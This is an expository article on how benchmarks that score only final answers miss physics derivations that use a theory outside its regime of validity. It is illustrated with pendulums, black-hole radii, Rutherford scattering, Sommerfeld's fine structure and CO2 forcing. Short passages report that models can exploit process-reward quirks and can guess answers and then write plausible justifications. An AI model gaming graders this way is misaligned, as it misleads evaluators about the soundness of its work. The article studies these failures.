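# Right answers from the wrong theory: final-answer scoring and rubric grading of derivations by reasoning models

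## Derivations, regimes of validity and the scoring of answers

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Crossing out the two 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. A teacher who checks only the final answer will give the pupil full marks for 16/64.

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of steps before answering, can be right in the same accidental way. Researchers compare them on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with an answer key), and many benchmarks in physics and mathematics mark only the final answer. This is enough for much of what people want to know about a model. But the score is a less reliable sign that the model can pick the physics that applies to a new situation, because a derivation can use the wrong physics and still reach the number in the key.

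### Theories and where they hold

A derivation is the written series of steps from a problem statement to an answer. In physics, these steps rest on a theory, a body of laws such as Newtonian mechanics or special relativity. They usually also rest on approximations, in which the solver replaces an exact expression with a simpler one and accepts a small error. Theories and approximations hold only under certain conditions. The regime of validity of a theory or formula is the range of conditions, such as speed, size, temperature or concentration, in which it holds to a stated accuracy.

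The textbook formula for a pendulum's period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. It comes from replacing sin θ with θ in the equation of motion. For modest swings, the true period is longer by a fraction of about θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the release angle in radians. The formula is therefore accurate to 1 percent for releases up to about 23 degrees, but to 0.1 percent only up to about 7, so its regime of validity depends on the accuracy required. At 90 degrees, few would call the formula valid, because the true period is 18 percent longer than it gives.

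The formula is a justified approximation for a 5-degree swing. The neglected correction is about 0.05 percent, so a grader would be wrong to deduct marks for omitting it.

A derivation can differ from the reference solution and still be valid, with nothing approximate or misapplied in it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from its model, Minerva. The task is to find the speed of a particle whose position at time t is (3 sin t/4, 3 cos t/4). The reference solution divides the circumference of the particle's circular path by the time of one revolution. Minerva instead differentiated the position and took the length of the resulting vector, and both methods give 3/4. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level physics, grades each model's own derivation without requiring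 it to match the reference, because physics problems often have several valid solution paths.

A wrong-regime derivation relies on a theory or formula outside its regime of validity, whether or not its answer is right. Suppose a bob on a light rod, released from 90 degrees, has a period of 2.37 seconds, and a solver must find the period on a rod four times as long, released from the same angle. The solver puts 2.37 seconds into the small-angle formula, gets a rod length of about 1.40 metres, multiplies it by four, and puts the new length back into the formula. The result, 4.74 seconds, is correct, even though the original rod is actually 1.00 metre long, because the error introduced in calculating the length cancels when the solver uses the same formula to calculate the new period.

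Benchmark builders already have categories for ideas close to regimes of validity. *UGPhysics* (2025), a set of 5,520 undergraduate problems in English and Chinese, has a category called "laws application", which covers the conditions and scope of a law and whether it applies to a given scenario. The benchmark still marks only the final answer, so a model can score in that category without discussing scope. Lewkowycz and colleagues labelled 16 of 201 failures by their smallest model as consistent reasoning that relies on a fact that "does not hold in the given context". All 201 had wrong final answers, so the count excludes cases where the same mistake led to a right answer.

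### One response on its way to a mark

Answer matching extracts the final answer from a response and marks it right if it equals the benchmark's reference answer, exactly or within a tolerance. Suppose a benchmark includes the pendulum problem with the reference answer 4.74 s, and a model responds with the derivation with the 1.40-metre rod.

The prompt shapes the response before any program runs. *UGPhysics* tells the model to finish with a sentence that gives its answer in a box, using a typesetting command that draws a frame round an expression, with the unit outside the box. Lewkowycz and colleagues used a fixed closing phrase for the same purpose. The instruction sets the form of the last line but does not require the model to state its assumptions, so the response may omit the reason for choosing the small-angle formula.

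The next step, extraction, discards the most. A program finds the box and copies its contents. If a response has several boxes, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last, since a model may revise its answer partway through. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) describes fallback rules that search for bare numbers or concluding phrases when the expected marker is absent. Extraction keeps only the string "4.74" from the pendulum response, so no later rule can recover the formula, the false rod length or any remark about the release angle.

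Normalisation then removes differences that should not count against a correct answer. For the numerical problems in their university-course set, Lewkowycz and colleagues strip units and convert the rest to a number. For algebra, they subtract one expression from the other and use a symbolic mathematics program to check that the difference simplifies to zero, so 1/√3 matches √3/3. This loses the unit and the algebraic form, either of which might have been a clue to the method. *UGPhysics* goes further. It writes numbers in scientific notation and compares only the part in front of the power of ten, so 55 ms matches 0.055 s, but 47.4 seconds would also match 4.74 seconds. It also deletes physical constants from expressions, because physicists often leave them out by convention. *AutoVerifier* (2026) is stricter. When the reference is 6.79 Nm, it accepts a bare 6.79 only if the question itself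 fixes the unit and the response gives a single final value.

The comparison allows a tolerance for rounding. In *UGPhysics* it is 1 percent, so any answer from about 4.69 to 4.79 passes, and the score does not record the remaining discrepancy. This tolerance is the scorer's only accuracy requirement, and it applies to the final answer, not to the formula used to derive it.

The last step produces the mark. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers, responses from which no answer could be extracted, and failures such as timeouts. Under 0-or-1 marking, the last three all get a 0. The pendulum response is a false positive, meaning a solution that gets a 1 for its final answer although its derivation is unsound.

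Some pipelines add a second check, but only for answers that fail the first. *UGPhysics* sends answers that its rules reject to a language model, GPT-4o, along with the full solution. Answers that the rules accept don't get this review, even if their derivations are wrong. *UGPhysics* reports 98 percent agreement between the whole procedure and human judgement on 100 examples, but the humans checked whether each solution agreed with the reference answer. The result is therefore evidence that the procedure matches answers reliably, but not that it detects faulty derivations.

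*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99 percent of the time. They usually err by rejecting correct answers, recognising an average of 86 to 93 percent of them in mathematics and only 35 to 58 percent on general-science questions. These figures usually count an answer as correct if the final answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, and that a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive if the reasoning counts too.

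### Grading more than the answer

Outcome-only grading uses only the final answer in a response, usually through answer matching. Answer matching is inexpensive to run, needs no human grader once the answer key exists, and treats usual and unusual valid derivations alike. Process-aware grading is any grading that also takes the derivation into account.

Step grading is process-aware grading that judges each step in turn or finds the first false one. Xu and colleagues break a response into its key steps and give each 1, 0.5 or 0. Every model they tested had a higher average step score than answer accuracy (47.6 against 33.7 percent for the model with the best answers), so good steps often precede a wrong answer. These averages don't show how often bad steps precede a right one. Researchers also train process reward models to score steps automatically, but according to *VeriGate* (2026), a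 model trained against such scores can learn to exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. The pendulum response would be hard for any step grader to judge, because each line follows from the one before and the arithmetic is correct. The error is in the opening formula, which applies to small swings, and a grader will catch it only by checking the formula against the 90 degrees in the problem.

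A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which a solution meets or fails. A strategy rubric is written for one problem and covers which theory the solver chose, whether it applies, and whether the solver justified it. For the pendulum, one criterion could require an argument that holds at large angles, such as that the period at a fixed release angle is proportional to √L. The rubric's writer can make this criterion a gate, so that a solution that fails it cannot pass, however many points it earns elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi list misspecified criteria, as well as wrong verdicts, among the errors of rubric-based scoring.

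A judge model is a language model used to grade another model's response, whether the final answer or the derivation. In the *UGPhysics* pipeline, GPT-4o is given the derivation but is asked only whether the answer agrees with the key, so the purpose is still outcome-only grading. Xu and colleagues average the grades that three judge models give to the steps, and they checked this protocol against human experts' grades on 800 responses. Judge models have weaknesses that rule-based grading does not. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite work in which some judge models approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

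Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on the same 0 or 1. The model writes several responses to a problem, a checker marks each one, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. If the checker reads only the final answer, a derivation that uses the wrong regime but reaches the answer in the key earns the same reward as a sound one.

### Early history, 2022 to 2023

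An early hand count of false positives comes from the Minerva paper. Lewkowycz and colleagues, at Google, marked answers "independent of the quality" of the reasoning before them, and wanted to know what this let through. They took 100 random questions from MATH, a dataset of school mathematics problems, with twenty at each of five difficulty levels, and read the solutions of their mid-sized model. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they estimated that 8 percent had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The rate was below 5 percent at the easiest level and 30 percent at the hardest, though with twenty questions to a level that 30 percent stands for six solutions at most. (The denominator is solutions with right answers. Studies of checkers often use "false-positive rate" for the share of incorrect responses that a checker accepts, and the two do not compare.)

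The Minerva team also checked the problems where they expected false positives to be most common, those for which only one of 256 attempts gave the correct answer. They classified ten of 25 such solutions as one of three types of false positive, although the paper uses an estimate of roughly 30 percent. One of the ten solutions counts the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. The range contains 226 integers, four of which are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva reached 222 by cubing 25 and 250, taking the base-10 logarithms of the results to be 4 and 7, computing 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and subtracting that from 226.

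*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training feedback on the final answer (outcome feedback) with feedback on the steps (process feedback), using grade-school word problems. It measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems answered wrongly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution has at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators. A model trained on final answers alone and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions had similar final-answer errors, 23.5 and 22.3 percent, but their trace errors were 19.8 and 11.4 percent. The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure could be anywhere from 7.9 to 31.7 percent, depending on whether one or both annotators had to object.

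In the same study, however, the lowest trace error, 3.4 percent, came from a system trained first on human-written solutions and then against a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. The reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset.

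In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared reward models trained on steps with reward models trained on outcomes, using the harder MATH problems and 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Each model picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. The step-trained model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2 percent of a 500-problem test set, and did better than the outcome-trained model. In a smaller experiment, they trained an outcome model on the step-trained model's verdicts on whole solutions instead of on final-answer checks. The resulting model was noticeably better, which they attributed to better treatment of right answers with wrong reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence that such false positives do harm as training labels. But they measured success by the final answer throughout, so the 78.2 percent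 includes any solutions that were right for a bad reason.

More recent work has changed the picture that these three papers gave.

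## Physics cases in which an inapplicable theory gives the right answer

Minerva's count of the non-cubes was right only because of the particular numbers in the problem. If the range had run to 1,000, the same steps would have found six cubes where there are eight. Physics has false positives that are harder to detect, in which a theory that does not apply gives the right formula. Changing the numbers cannot expose the mistake, which appears only when someone applies the same theory to a different question.

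### The radius from which light cannot escape

In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m can escape from the surface of a star of mass M and radius r if its kinetic energy is at least the energy it needs to climb out of the star's gravity. The threshold is ½mv² = GMm/r, where v is the body's speed and G is the gravitational constant. The mass m cancels, and setting v equal to the speed of light, c, gives r = 2GM/c², which is about 3 km for the Sun and just under 1 cm for the Earth.

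The English clergyman John Michell published essentially this argument in 1784, in *On the Means of Discovering the Distance, Magnitude, &c*. He supposed that gravity attracts particles of light as it attracts everything else. Working with areas in a diagram, he found that a star as dense as the Sun but 497 times as wide would pull all its light back (modern values give about 485). Montgomery, Orchiston and Whittingham (2009) write in *Michell, Laplace and the Origin of the Black Hole Concept* that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same idea independently and published an algebraic proof in 1799.

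General relativity describes gravity as curved spacetime instead of a force. *Heuristic approach to the Schwarzschild geometry* describes the spacetime around a non-rotating spherical mass M, using the time measured by clocks that fall towards it from rest at a great distance. In these coordinates, a radial light ray has velocity dr/dt = −√(2GM/r) ± c, with the plus sign for a ray aimed outwards. At the Schwarzschild radius, r = 2GM/c², the two terms cancel for an outward ray, so it stays at that radius. Inside that radius, even a ray aimed outwards moves inwards.

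The first line of the Newtonian derivation wrongly applies ½mv² to light. That expression gives the kinetic energy of a body with mass that moves much more slowly than c, and light has no mass and moves at c. The derivation also implies that light leaves Michell's star, slows, stops and falls back, so an observer close enough would see it. In general relativity, the light never gets out. In the Newtonian account, a rocket with enough fuel could also leave the star at walking pace, because escape speed limits only unpowered projectiles. *Schwarzschild and Kerr Solutions of Einstein's Field Equation* (2015) notes that the argument matters only if nothing can travel faster than c, which Newtonian mechanics does not require.

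Much of the agreement comes from units. The only length that G, M and c can form is GM/c², so any theory that uses just these three must give a pure number times GM/c². Strassler (2022) writes the escape radius this way and leaves the number unspecified. Units do not fix the number, but the shared factor of 2 has some basis. The inward speed √(2GM/r) in the relativistic formula is exactly the Newtonian escape speed, so both calculations end by comparing the same expression with c. Pössel (2018), in *Relatively complicated?*, treats the shared factor as a coincidence, though. The agreement also depends on defining r as a circumference divided by 2π. In another common radial coordinate, the same surface lies at GM/(2c²).

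Newtonian mechanics and general relativity predict different deflections for light that grazes the Sun. In Newtonian mechanics, a particle that passes the Sun at distance b with speed c picks up a sideways velocity of 2GM/bc. Dividing by c gives a deflection of 2GM/bc², or about 0.875 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. In general relativity, the light bends as it would in a medium with refractive index 1 + 2GM/rc². Half of the excess over 1 comes from the slowing of clocks near the Sun and half from the curvature of space. The deflection is therefore 4GM/bc², or 1.75 arcseconds. Henry Cavendish and Johann von Soldner both did the Newtonian calculation. *Henry Cavendish, Johann von Soldner, and the deflection of light* (1988) notes that experiment confirms the relativistic value, which is twice theirs.

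Newtonian gravity gives half the correct deflection of light at the Sun's surface, where the field is weak (GM/rc² is about two millionths), but it gives exactly the right value for the Schwarzschild radius, where the field is strong. A solver who thinks of Newtonian gravity as the theory for weak fields would expect the reverse. Both problems involve motion at the speed of light, which puts them outside the Newtonian regime whatever the strength of the field.

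Michell also wanted to weigh stars by the slowing of their light, which on his theory should reach a distant observer at c√(1 − 2GM/rc²). In general relativity the light arrives at c, but its frequency is reduced by exactly the factor Michell derived for its speed, √(1 − 2GM/rc²).

### Rutherford scattering

Two charged particles that repel each other have potential energy K/r, where r is their separation and K depends only on the charges. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford used this repulsion to explain why a few alpha particles (helium nuclei) bounce back from gold foil. Suppose the target is heavy enough to stay put and the incoming particle has mass m, speed v and kinetic energy E. Without the repulsion, it would miss the centre of the target by a distance b, the impact parameter.

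The classical orbit is a hyperbola, and the particle leaves with its original speed. A deflection through an angle θ therefore changes its momentum by 2mv sin(θ/2), along the hyperbola's axis of symmetry. The force has to supply this change. Because angular momentum stays at mvb, the sum of the force over time becomes a sum over angle, which comes to 2K cos(θ/2)/vb. Equating the two expressions gives

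b = (K/2E) cot(θ/2).

Experimenters count particles at an angle, so they need the differential cross-section: the area of the incoming beam that ends up near θ, per unit of solid angle. It equals (b/sin θ)|db/dθ|, which works out as

dσ/dΩ = (K/4E)² / sin⁴(θ/2).

In quantum mechanics the incoming particle is a wave, and the cross-section is the squared magnitude of a scattering amplitude f. In the Born approximation, which applies to weak forces, f is proportional to the Fourier transform of the potential energy. For the potential energy K/r, the transform is 4πK/q², where ħq = 2mv sin(θ/2) is the change of momentum and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Planck's constant cancels, giving f = −K/(4E sin²(θ/2)), and the squared magnitude of f is Rutherford's formula. The exact solution, for a force of any strength, differs from this f only by a phase factor, a complex number of magnitude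 1, so it gives the same cross-section.

Classical orbits are a justified approximation when η = K/ħv is large, because the size of the orbit is then much greater than the particle's wavelength. For a 5 MeV alpha particle and a gold nucleus, η is about 22, so Rutherford was justified in using hyperbolic orbits. For a 1 keV electron and a bare proton, η is about 0.12 in magnitude. (The force is attractive, which changes the sign of K but not the cross-section.) A 90-degree deflection of this electron needs an impact parameter of about 0.0007 nanometres. By the uncertainty principle, confining the electron that closely would give it a sideways momentum at least four times its total momentum. The classical derivation therefore fails when it assigns the electron an impact parameter, yet it gives the right cross-section.

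For a potential energy of K/rⁿ, the classical and Born cross-sections grow as the same power of K only when n = 1. The classical length scale is (K/E) to the power 1/n, so the classical cross-section grows as K to the power 2/n, while the Born cross-section always grows as K². Matching the angular dependence as well requires an extra symmetry of the K/r potential, the one that also makes planetary orbits close on themselves. This symmetry fixes how the exact amplitude varies with angle except for a phase, and η enters the angular dependence only through that phase.

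The classical calculation fails when the two particles are identical. In the centre-of-mass frame, they fly apart in opposite directions, so a detector at angle θ counts both projectiles deflected through θ and targets that recoil towards it when the projectile is deflected through 180° − θ. A classical solver adds the cross-sections for these two cases. At θ = 90°, sin⁴(θ/2) is ¼ and each cross-section is K²/4E², where E is now the total kinetic energy in this frame. The sum is K²/2E².

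In quantum mechanics, there is no fact about which of two identical particles reached the detector, so the solver must combine the amplitudes before squaring. For particles without spin, such as alpha particles, the amplitudes add, giving |f + f|² = 4|f|² = K²/E², twice the classical answer. For protons with randomly oriented spins, the amplitudes add in a quarter of the collisions and subtract in the rest, and at 90 degrees the subtracted amplitudes cancel. The electrical cross-section is then ¼ × 4|f|² = K²/4E², half the classical answer. Nevill Mott predicted the doubling in 1930, and James Chadwick confirmed it the same year with alpha particles in helium.

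The classical solver would have missed the error even after checking that η is large. At exactly 90 degrees the two phases are equal for every η, so the factor of 2 remains. As η grows, the cross-section oscillates faster with angle, and a detector that covers a wide enough range of angles records the classical average. Whether the classical sum is valid therefore depends on the detector as well as on the particles.

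### The fine structure of hydrogen

In 1887 Albert Michelson discovered that the red line in hydrogen's spectrum is several closely spaced lines. Niels Bohr's 1913 model, in which the electron circles the nucleus only on certain orbits, gave the position of the line but not this fine structure. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained the fine structure by adding elliptical orbits and special relativity. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, sets out the two rules that select the orbits. The angular momentum is n_φ ħ, and the radial momentum p_r, integrated over one trip in and out, is n_r h, where h is Planck's constant and n_φ and n_r are whole numbers.

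For an electron of total energy E around a nucleus of charge number Z, special relativity makes p_r² a constant plus a term in 1/r and a term in 1/r². Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, gives the integral for every momentum of this form. The radial rule becomes

ZαE/√(m²c⁴ − E²) = n_r + √(n_φ² − Z²α²),

where m is the electron's mass and α, about 1/137, is the fine-structure constant. Writing N for the right-hand side and solving for E gives Sommerfeld's energy levels, E = mc²/√(1 + Z²α²/N²).

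Paul Dirac's 1928 equation describes the electron as a relativistic wave with spin, an angular momentum of its own. Separating out the angles leaves an equation for how the wave varies with r. This equation has solutions that decay at large distances only for certain energies. Those energies satisfy the condition above with j + ½ in place of n_φ, where j is the total angular momentum in units of ħ and can be 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on. Since j + ½ takes the same whole-number values as n_φ, the energy levels are identical.

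Sommerfeld's derivation uses classical mechanics outside its regime as soon as it gives the electron an orbit, with a position and a velocity at each moment. It also omits spin. The usual modern account divides the fine structure into a correction for relativistic motion, an interaction between spin and orbit, and the Darwin term. The Darwin term arises, according to the online textbook LibreTexts, because the electron's rapid small-scale fluctuations smear out the pull of the nucleus, and it affects only states with no orbital angular momentum. For hydrogen's second energy level, in units of α⁴mc²/32 (about 0.000045 electronvolts), the corrections are:

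| State | Relativistic motion | Spin and orbit | Darwin term | Total | Sommerfeld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s, j = 1/2 | −13/4 | 0 | +2 | −5/4 | −5/4 |
| 2p, j = 1/2 | −7/12 | −2/3 | 0 | −5/4 | −5/4 |
| 2p, j = 3/2 | −7/12 | +1/3 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Sommerfeld included only the relativistic motion of an electron on an orbit, yet he got the correct total for the corrections. A wave theory with relativity but without spin gives only the first column of corrections and separates the levels by 8/3 units instead of 1. Erwin Schrödinger did this calculation and withdrew the paper. In a 1956 letter that Suslov quotes, Schrödinger wrote that Sommerfeld's derivation gives the experimental result "only fortuitously".

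In *Torus quantization for spinning particles*, Keppeler explains the agreement by approximating Dirac's equation with classical orbits. He finds that the electron's wave nature adds ½ to each of Sommerfeld's whole numbers, while spin adds or subtracts another ½. The results are again whole numbers, so the energy levels don't change. The spin term in the angular rule is ½ for any spherically symmetric system, but the one in the radial rule just happens to be ½ for this problem. Keppeler calls the outcome "a freak of nature".

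The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the match between Sommerfeld's result and Dirac's was not luck. Sommerfeld's ellipse slowly turns, tracing a rosette, and he simplified the problem by using a rotating frame in which the ellipse closes. As Vickers reports, Biedenharn found a parallel transformation of Dirac's equation that removes the spin in the same way and becomes Sommerfeld's rotating frame in the classical limit. This explains why the match is exact, which saying that two errors cancelled does not. But Biedenharn also claimed that wave mechanics by itself makes no difference to the answer, and Vickers points out that he showed this only for the atom without relativity. With relativity, wave mechanics does change the answer if spin is left out, as Schrödinger's 8/3 shows.

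The two theories predict different numbers of spectral lines. Hydrogen's red light comes from jumps between the third energy level, which the fine structure splits into three, and the second, which it splits into two. Sommerfeld's theory gives six lines if every jump can happen, and three if n_φ must change by one. Dirac's theory also allows jumps in which j stays the same, and gives five. Loinger, in *Dirac's Fine-Structure Formula for an "Abnormally High" Nuclear Charge*, credits Hermann Weyl with observing that Dirac's theory has these extra lines, and adds that this agrees with experiment. Between 1916 and 1926, physicists tried six versions of Sommerfeld's theory with different rules for the jumps, and according to Vickers each was imperfect in some way. Keppeler points out that Sommerfeld's method also could not give the number of states at each energy.

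### How such agreements arise

A theory that doesn't apply can still give nearly the right answer if its errors cancel. The clearest example is Paul Drude's 1900 theory, which treats the electrons in a metal as a gas of classical particles. It predicts the Lorenz number, which is a metal's thermal conductivity divided by its electrical conductivity and by the temperature. The predicted value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K², and the typical measured value is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) explains why the two are so close. The Lorenz number depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity. At room temperature, Drude's theory makes the squared speed about 100 times too small and the heat capacity about 100 times too large. Drude also made a factor-of-2 error in his original derivation, so he obtained 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is closer to the measured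 value than his theory's actual prediction.

Pizzochero then corrects the errors one at a time. Correcting only the speed makes the Lorenz number about 100 times too large, and correcting only the heat capacity makes it about 100 times too small. The same test can reveal cancelling errors in other problems. If the solver of the pendulum problem had used the true length of the first rod, 1.00 metre, but kept the small-angle formula for the longer rod, the answer would have been 4.01 seconds instead of the correct 4.74. A grader who scores answers by how close they are to the correct value would give this solution less credit than the original, even though it has one fewer error.

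Other agreements come from a constraint that both theories obey. Units determine the escape radius up to a numerical factor, and a solver who remembered only GM/c² would have a fair chance of guessing that the factor is 2. Symmetry similarly constrains the scattering formula. Such agreements fail when the problem gains an ingredient that the constraint does not cover. If the nucleus is inside an atom, for instance, electrons screen its charge beyond some distance. The quantum cross-section is then finite in the forward direction, but the classical one for a smoothly fading force still grows without limit as θ goes to zero.

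Two theories can also give the same answer to a question because the answer doesn't depend on where they differ. Bohr got hydrogen's main energy levels right using only circular orbits because, without relativity, the energy of an elliptical orbit depends on the length of its major axis and not on how flattened it is. Vickers tests whether the missing ½ matters by adding it to the non-relativistic version of Sommerfeld's calculation. This changes the labels of the energy levels but not their values, so the omission cannot be cancelling another error. Rutherford's formula works for distinguishable particles because counting them at one angle discards the phase of the amplitude, which depends on η, but the phase does affect the count when the particles are identical.

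An answer such as 2GM/c² shows none of this, since it is the same whether the solver used Newton or Einstein.

### Whether predictive success shows a theory to be true

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar problem for decades. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are probably at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1963 that their success would otherwise be a cosmic coincidence. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

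Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that scientists now regard as false. One was the phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance that does not exist. He argued that if so many successful theories turned out false, success does not guarantee that current theories are true. In 1999 Stathis Psillos gave two answers, which Pizzochero summarises. The first is that many theories on the list were never mature enough to count. The second is that in the others, the claims that produced the successes often survived into later science, as Psillos argued for the theory that heat is a fluid. On this view, only the parts of a theory that produced its success deserve credit for it.

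Sommerfeld's formula is a hard test of that reply, because its prediction was so accurate and the orbits seem central to the derivation. In 2012 Vickers judged that a defence of this kind almost certainly could not work for it. By 2018 he had changed his mind, arguing that the success depended on the mathematical structure and that the orbits were a more specific picture than the result required. The turning of the ellipse in Sommerfeld's theory and the spin in Dirac's play the same role in relation to angular momentum, and each follows automatically once the theory is made relativistic.

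Keppeler's calculation is an obvious difficulty for Vickers's account. Adding the wave term without the spin term gives the wrong energy levels, so neither term seems irrelevant. Vickers answers that spin can be left out only in the semi-classical approximation, and that it is not a separable part of Dirac's equation. This is a fair objection to speaking of two independent errors, but it makes the part of Sommerfeld's theory credited with the success so abstract that it is hard to see how a physicist in 1916 could have identified it. Vickers largely accepts this. He thinks confidence in the orbits should also have risen after the success, though by far less than confidence in the structure, and he offers his account as advice on what to believe, not as a description of what physicists believed.

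He is less inclined than most physicists to attribute such successes to luck, but more willing than most realists to discount them. He argues that when many different assumptions lead to the same prediction, a false theory is more likely to make it, so success should raise confidence in each assumption by less. The same reasoning applies to exam questions. An answer of 2GM/c² is weak evidence that a solver used general relativity, because Newtonian mechanics gives the same result. An answer of 1.75 arcseconds for the Sun is better evidence, at least if the solver has not memorised it.

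Pizzochero doubts that a structural defence works for Drude's theory. The later theory did not keep Drude's equations for speed and heat capacity. In his equations, speed changes with temperature and heat capacity does not, when the reverse is true. A realist can reply that one lucky theory does not undermine the general pattern, which Pizzochero compares to saying that high marks usually reflect understanding even though a student sometimes gets one by cheating. He finds the reply weak because a claim about most theories does not help with any particular one.

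The reply is stronger for a benchmark, since an average over thousands of problems describes a general pattern, and lucky answers do not undermine it if they are rare enough. The reply does not help a grader decide whether a given derivation is sound. But the grader of a textbook problem, unlike the philosopher who has to infer a theory's truth from its success, already knows which theory applies and can read the derivation to see which one the solver used.

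## Why a scorer that reads only the answer cannot separate two derivations

A scorer that reads only the answer gives the Newtonian and relativistic derivations of 2GM/c² the same mark, because both end in the same expression. Improving the scorer does not help as long as it still reads only the answer.

### The argument

Let d be a derivation and a(d) its final answer. An outcome-only score depends on a(d) and on nothing else in the response, so it has the form

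s(d) = f(a(d)).

The rule f can be as elaborate as its designer likes, and it can use the problem statement and the reference answer. Now take two derivations with the same answer, so that a(d₁) = a(d₂). Then

s(d₁) = f(a(d₁)) = f(a(d₂)) = s(d₂).

The scorer reads only the final answer, and d₁ and d₂ differ only in their derivations, so it must give them the same mark. If 100 responses to a problem end in the same answer and 30 of them are unsound, the scorer must either pass the 30 unsound responses or fail the 70 sound ones.

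In practice f is usually answer matching, which gives a score of 0 or 1. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, write f this way for benchmarks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for training rewards.

A better extractor finds the answer in more responses, and a better normaliser recognises more equivalent expressions, but both still pass on only the answer, so the scorer keeps the form f(a(d)). A judge model that compares the final answer with the key has the same form, provided it follows its instructions. If it can see the whole response, the derivation may sway it, but it has no instructions on what to look for there, so its marks become less predictable and still don't check the theory. Polling several judges that use only the answer doesn't help either, because two derivations with the same answer still have the same chance of passing.

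*The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that when the score is a training reward, a model can do well by retrieving or guessing the answer and then writing a plausible justification.

The argument does not show that unsound derivations with right answers are common. It also assumes a fixed question. If the question asks for more, a(d) contains more, and two derivations that shared an answer may then have different ones.

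### Tolerance and the forcing from carbon dioxide

A scorer that accepts answers within a tolerance can give two derivations the same mark even when their answers differ slightly. How many wrong derivations pass depends on the problem, and carbon dioxide is a convenient example.

Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that follows from a change such as added carbon dioxide. A widely used formula, from the 2001 report of the IPCC's *Working Group I* (the IPCC is the United Nations panel on climate science), is

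ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the original concentration and C the new one. Romps, Seeley and Edman (2022), in *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm*, trace the logarithm to the way the gas absorbs infrared light. Each doubling stops the warm surface from radiating to space over a further, equally large part of the spectrum, and the cold stratosphere radiates there instead. Each doubling therefore adds about the same forcing.

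For a small rise, ln(C/C₀) is close to (C − C₀)/C₀, which gives the linear formula ΔF = 5.35(C − C₀)/C₀. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, use this pair as an example of a formula with a limited regime of validity. With C₀ = 280 parts per million (ppm), roughly the level before industrialisation, the two formulas give:

| Rise in CO₂ (ppm) | Linear (W/m²) | Logarithmic (W/m²) | Linear is too high by |
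|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 0.210 | 0.206 | 2% |
| 28 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 5% |
| 146 (the 2025 level) | 2.78 | 2.24 | 24% |
| 280 (a doubling) | 5.35 | 3.71 | 44% |

A scorer with a 5 percent tolerance passes the linear formula for any rise up to about 28 ppm, and one with a 1 percent tolerance passes it up to about 6 ppm.

A derivation that keeps only the first term of the logarithm's series expansion should often pass. If a solver with a rise of 5 ppm explains that the term is enough because the rise is small, the approximation is justified. Its error is 0.9 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty of about 10 percent that NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) gives for forcing formulas of this kind.

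Another solver may reach 0.096 by claiming that forcing from carbon dioxide is always proportional to the amount added. Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus (2025) show that forcing does rise linearly for some other gases, such as the refrigerant CFC-12, because the atmosphere contains too little of them to block much of the radiation at the wavelengths they absorb. For 5 ppm of carbon dioxide the formula is still within its regime, so this is not a wrong-regime derivation. But the stated reason is false, and the same solver would give 5.35 for a doubling. An answer matcher cannot distinguish the two solvers because the difference is in their derivations, where a reader can see it.

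The tolerance can also be looser than the accuracy a problem requires. Suppose a problem treats the logarithmic formula as exact and asks for the forcing from a 25 ppm rise to within 1 percent. The linear formula is not valid at that accuracy because its answer is 4.4 percent too high, but a scorer with a 5 percent tolerance accepts the answer.

Tightening the tolerance would fix that case, but some wrong derivations would pass at any tolerance. Suppose the question is how many times larger the forcing is for a quadrupling of carbon dioxide than for a doubling. The correct answer is ln 4/ln 2 = 2. A solver could apply the linear formula to the first doubling and get 5.35, then apply it to the second, using the doubled concentration as the new C₀, and get another 5.35. Each result is 44 percent too high, but the ratio of 10.70 to 5.35 is exactly 2, so the answer would pass even with a tolerance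 of zero.

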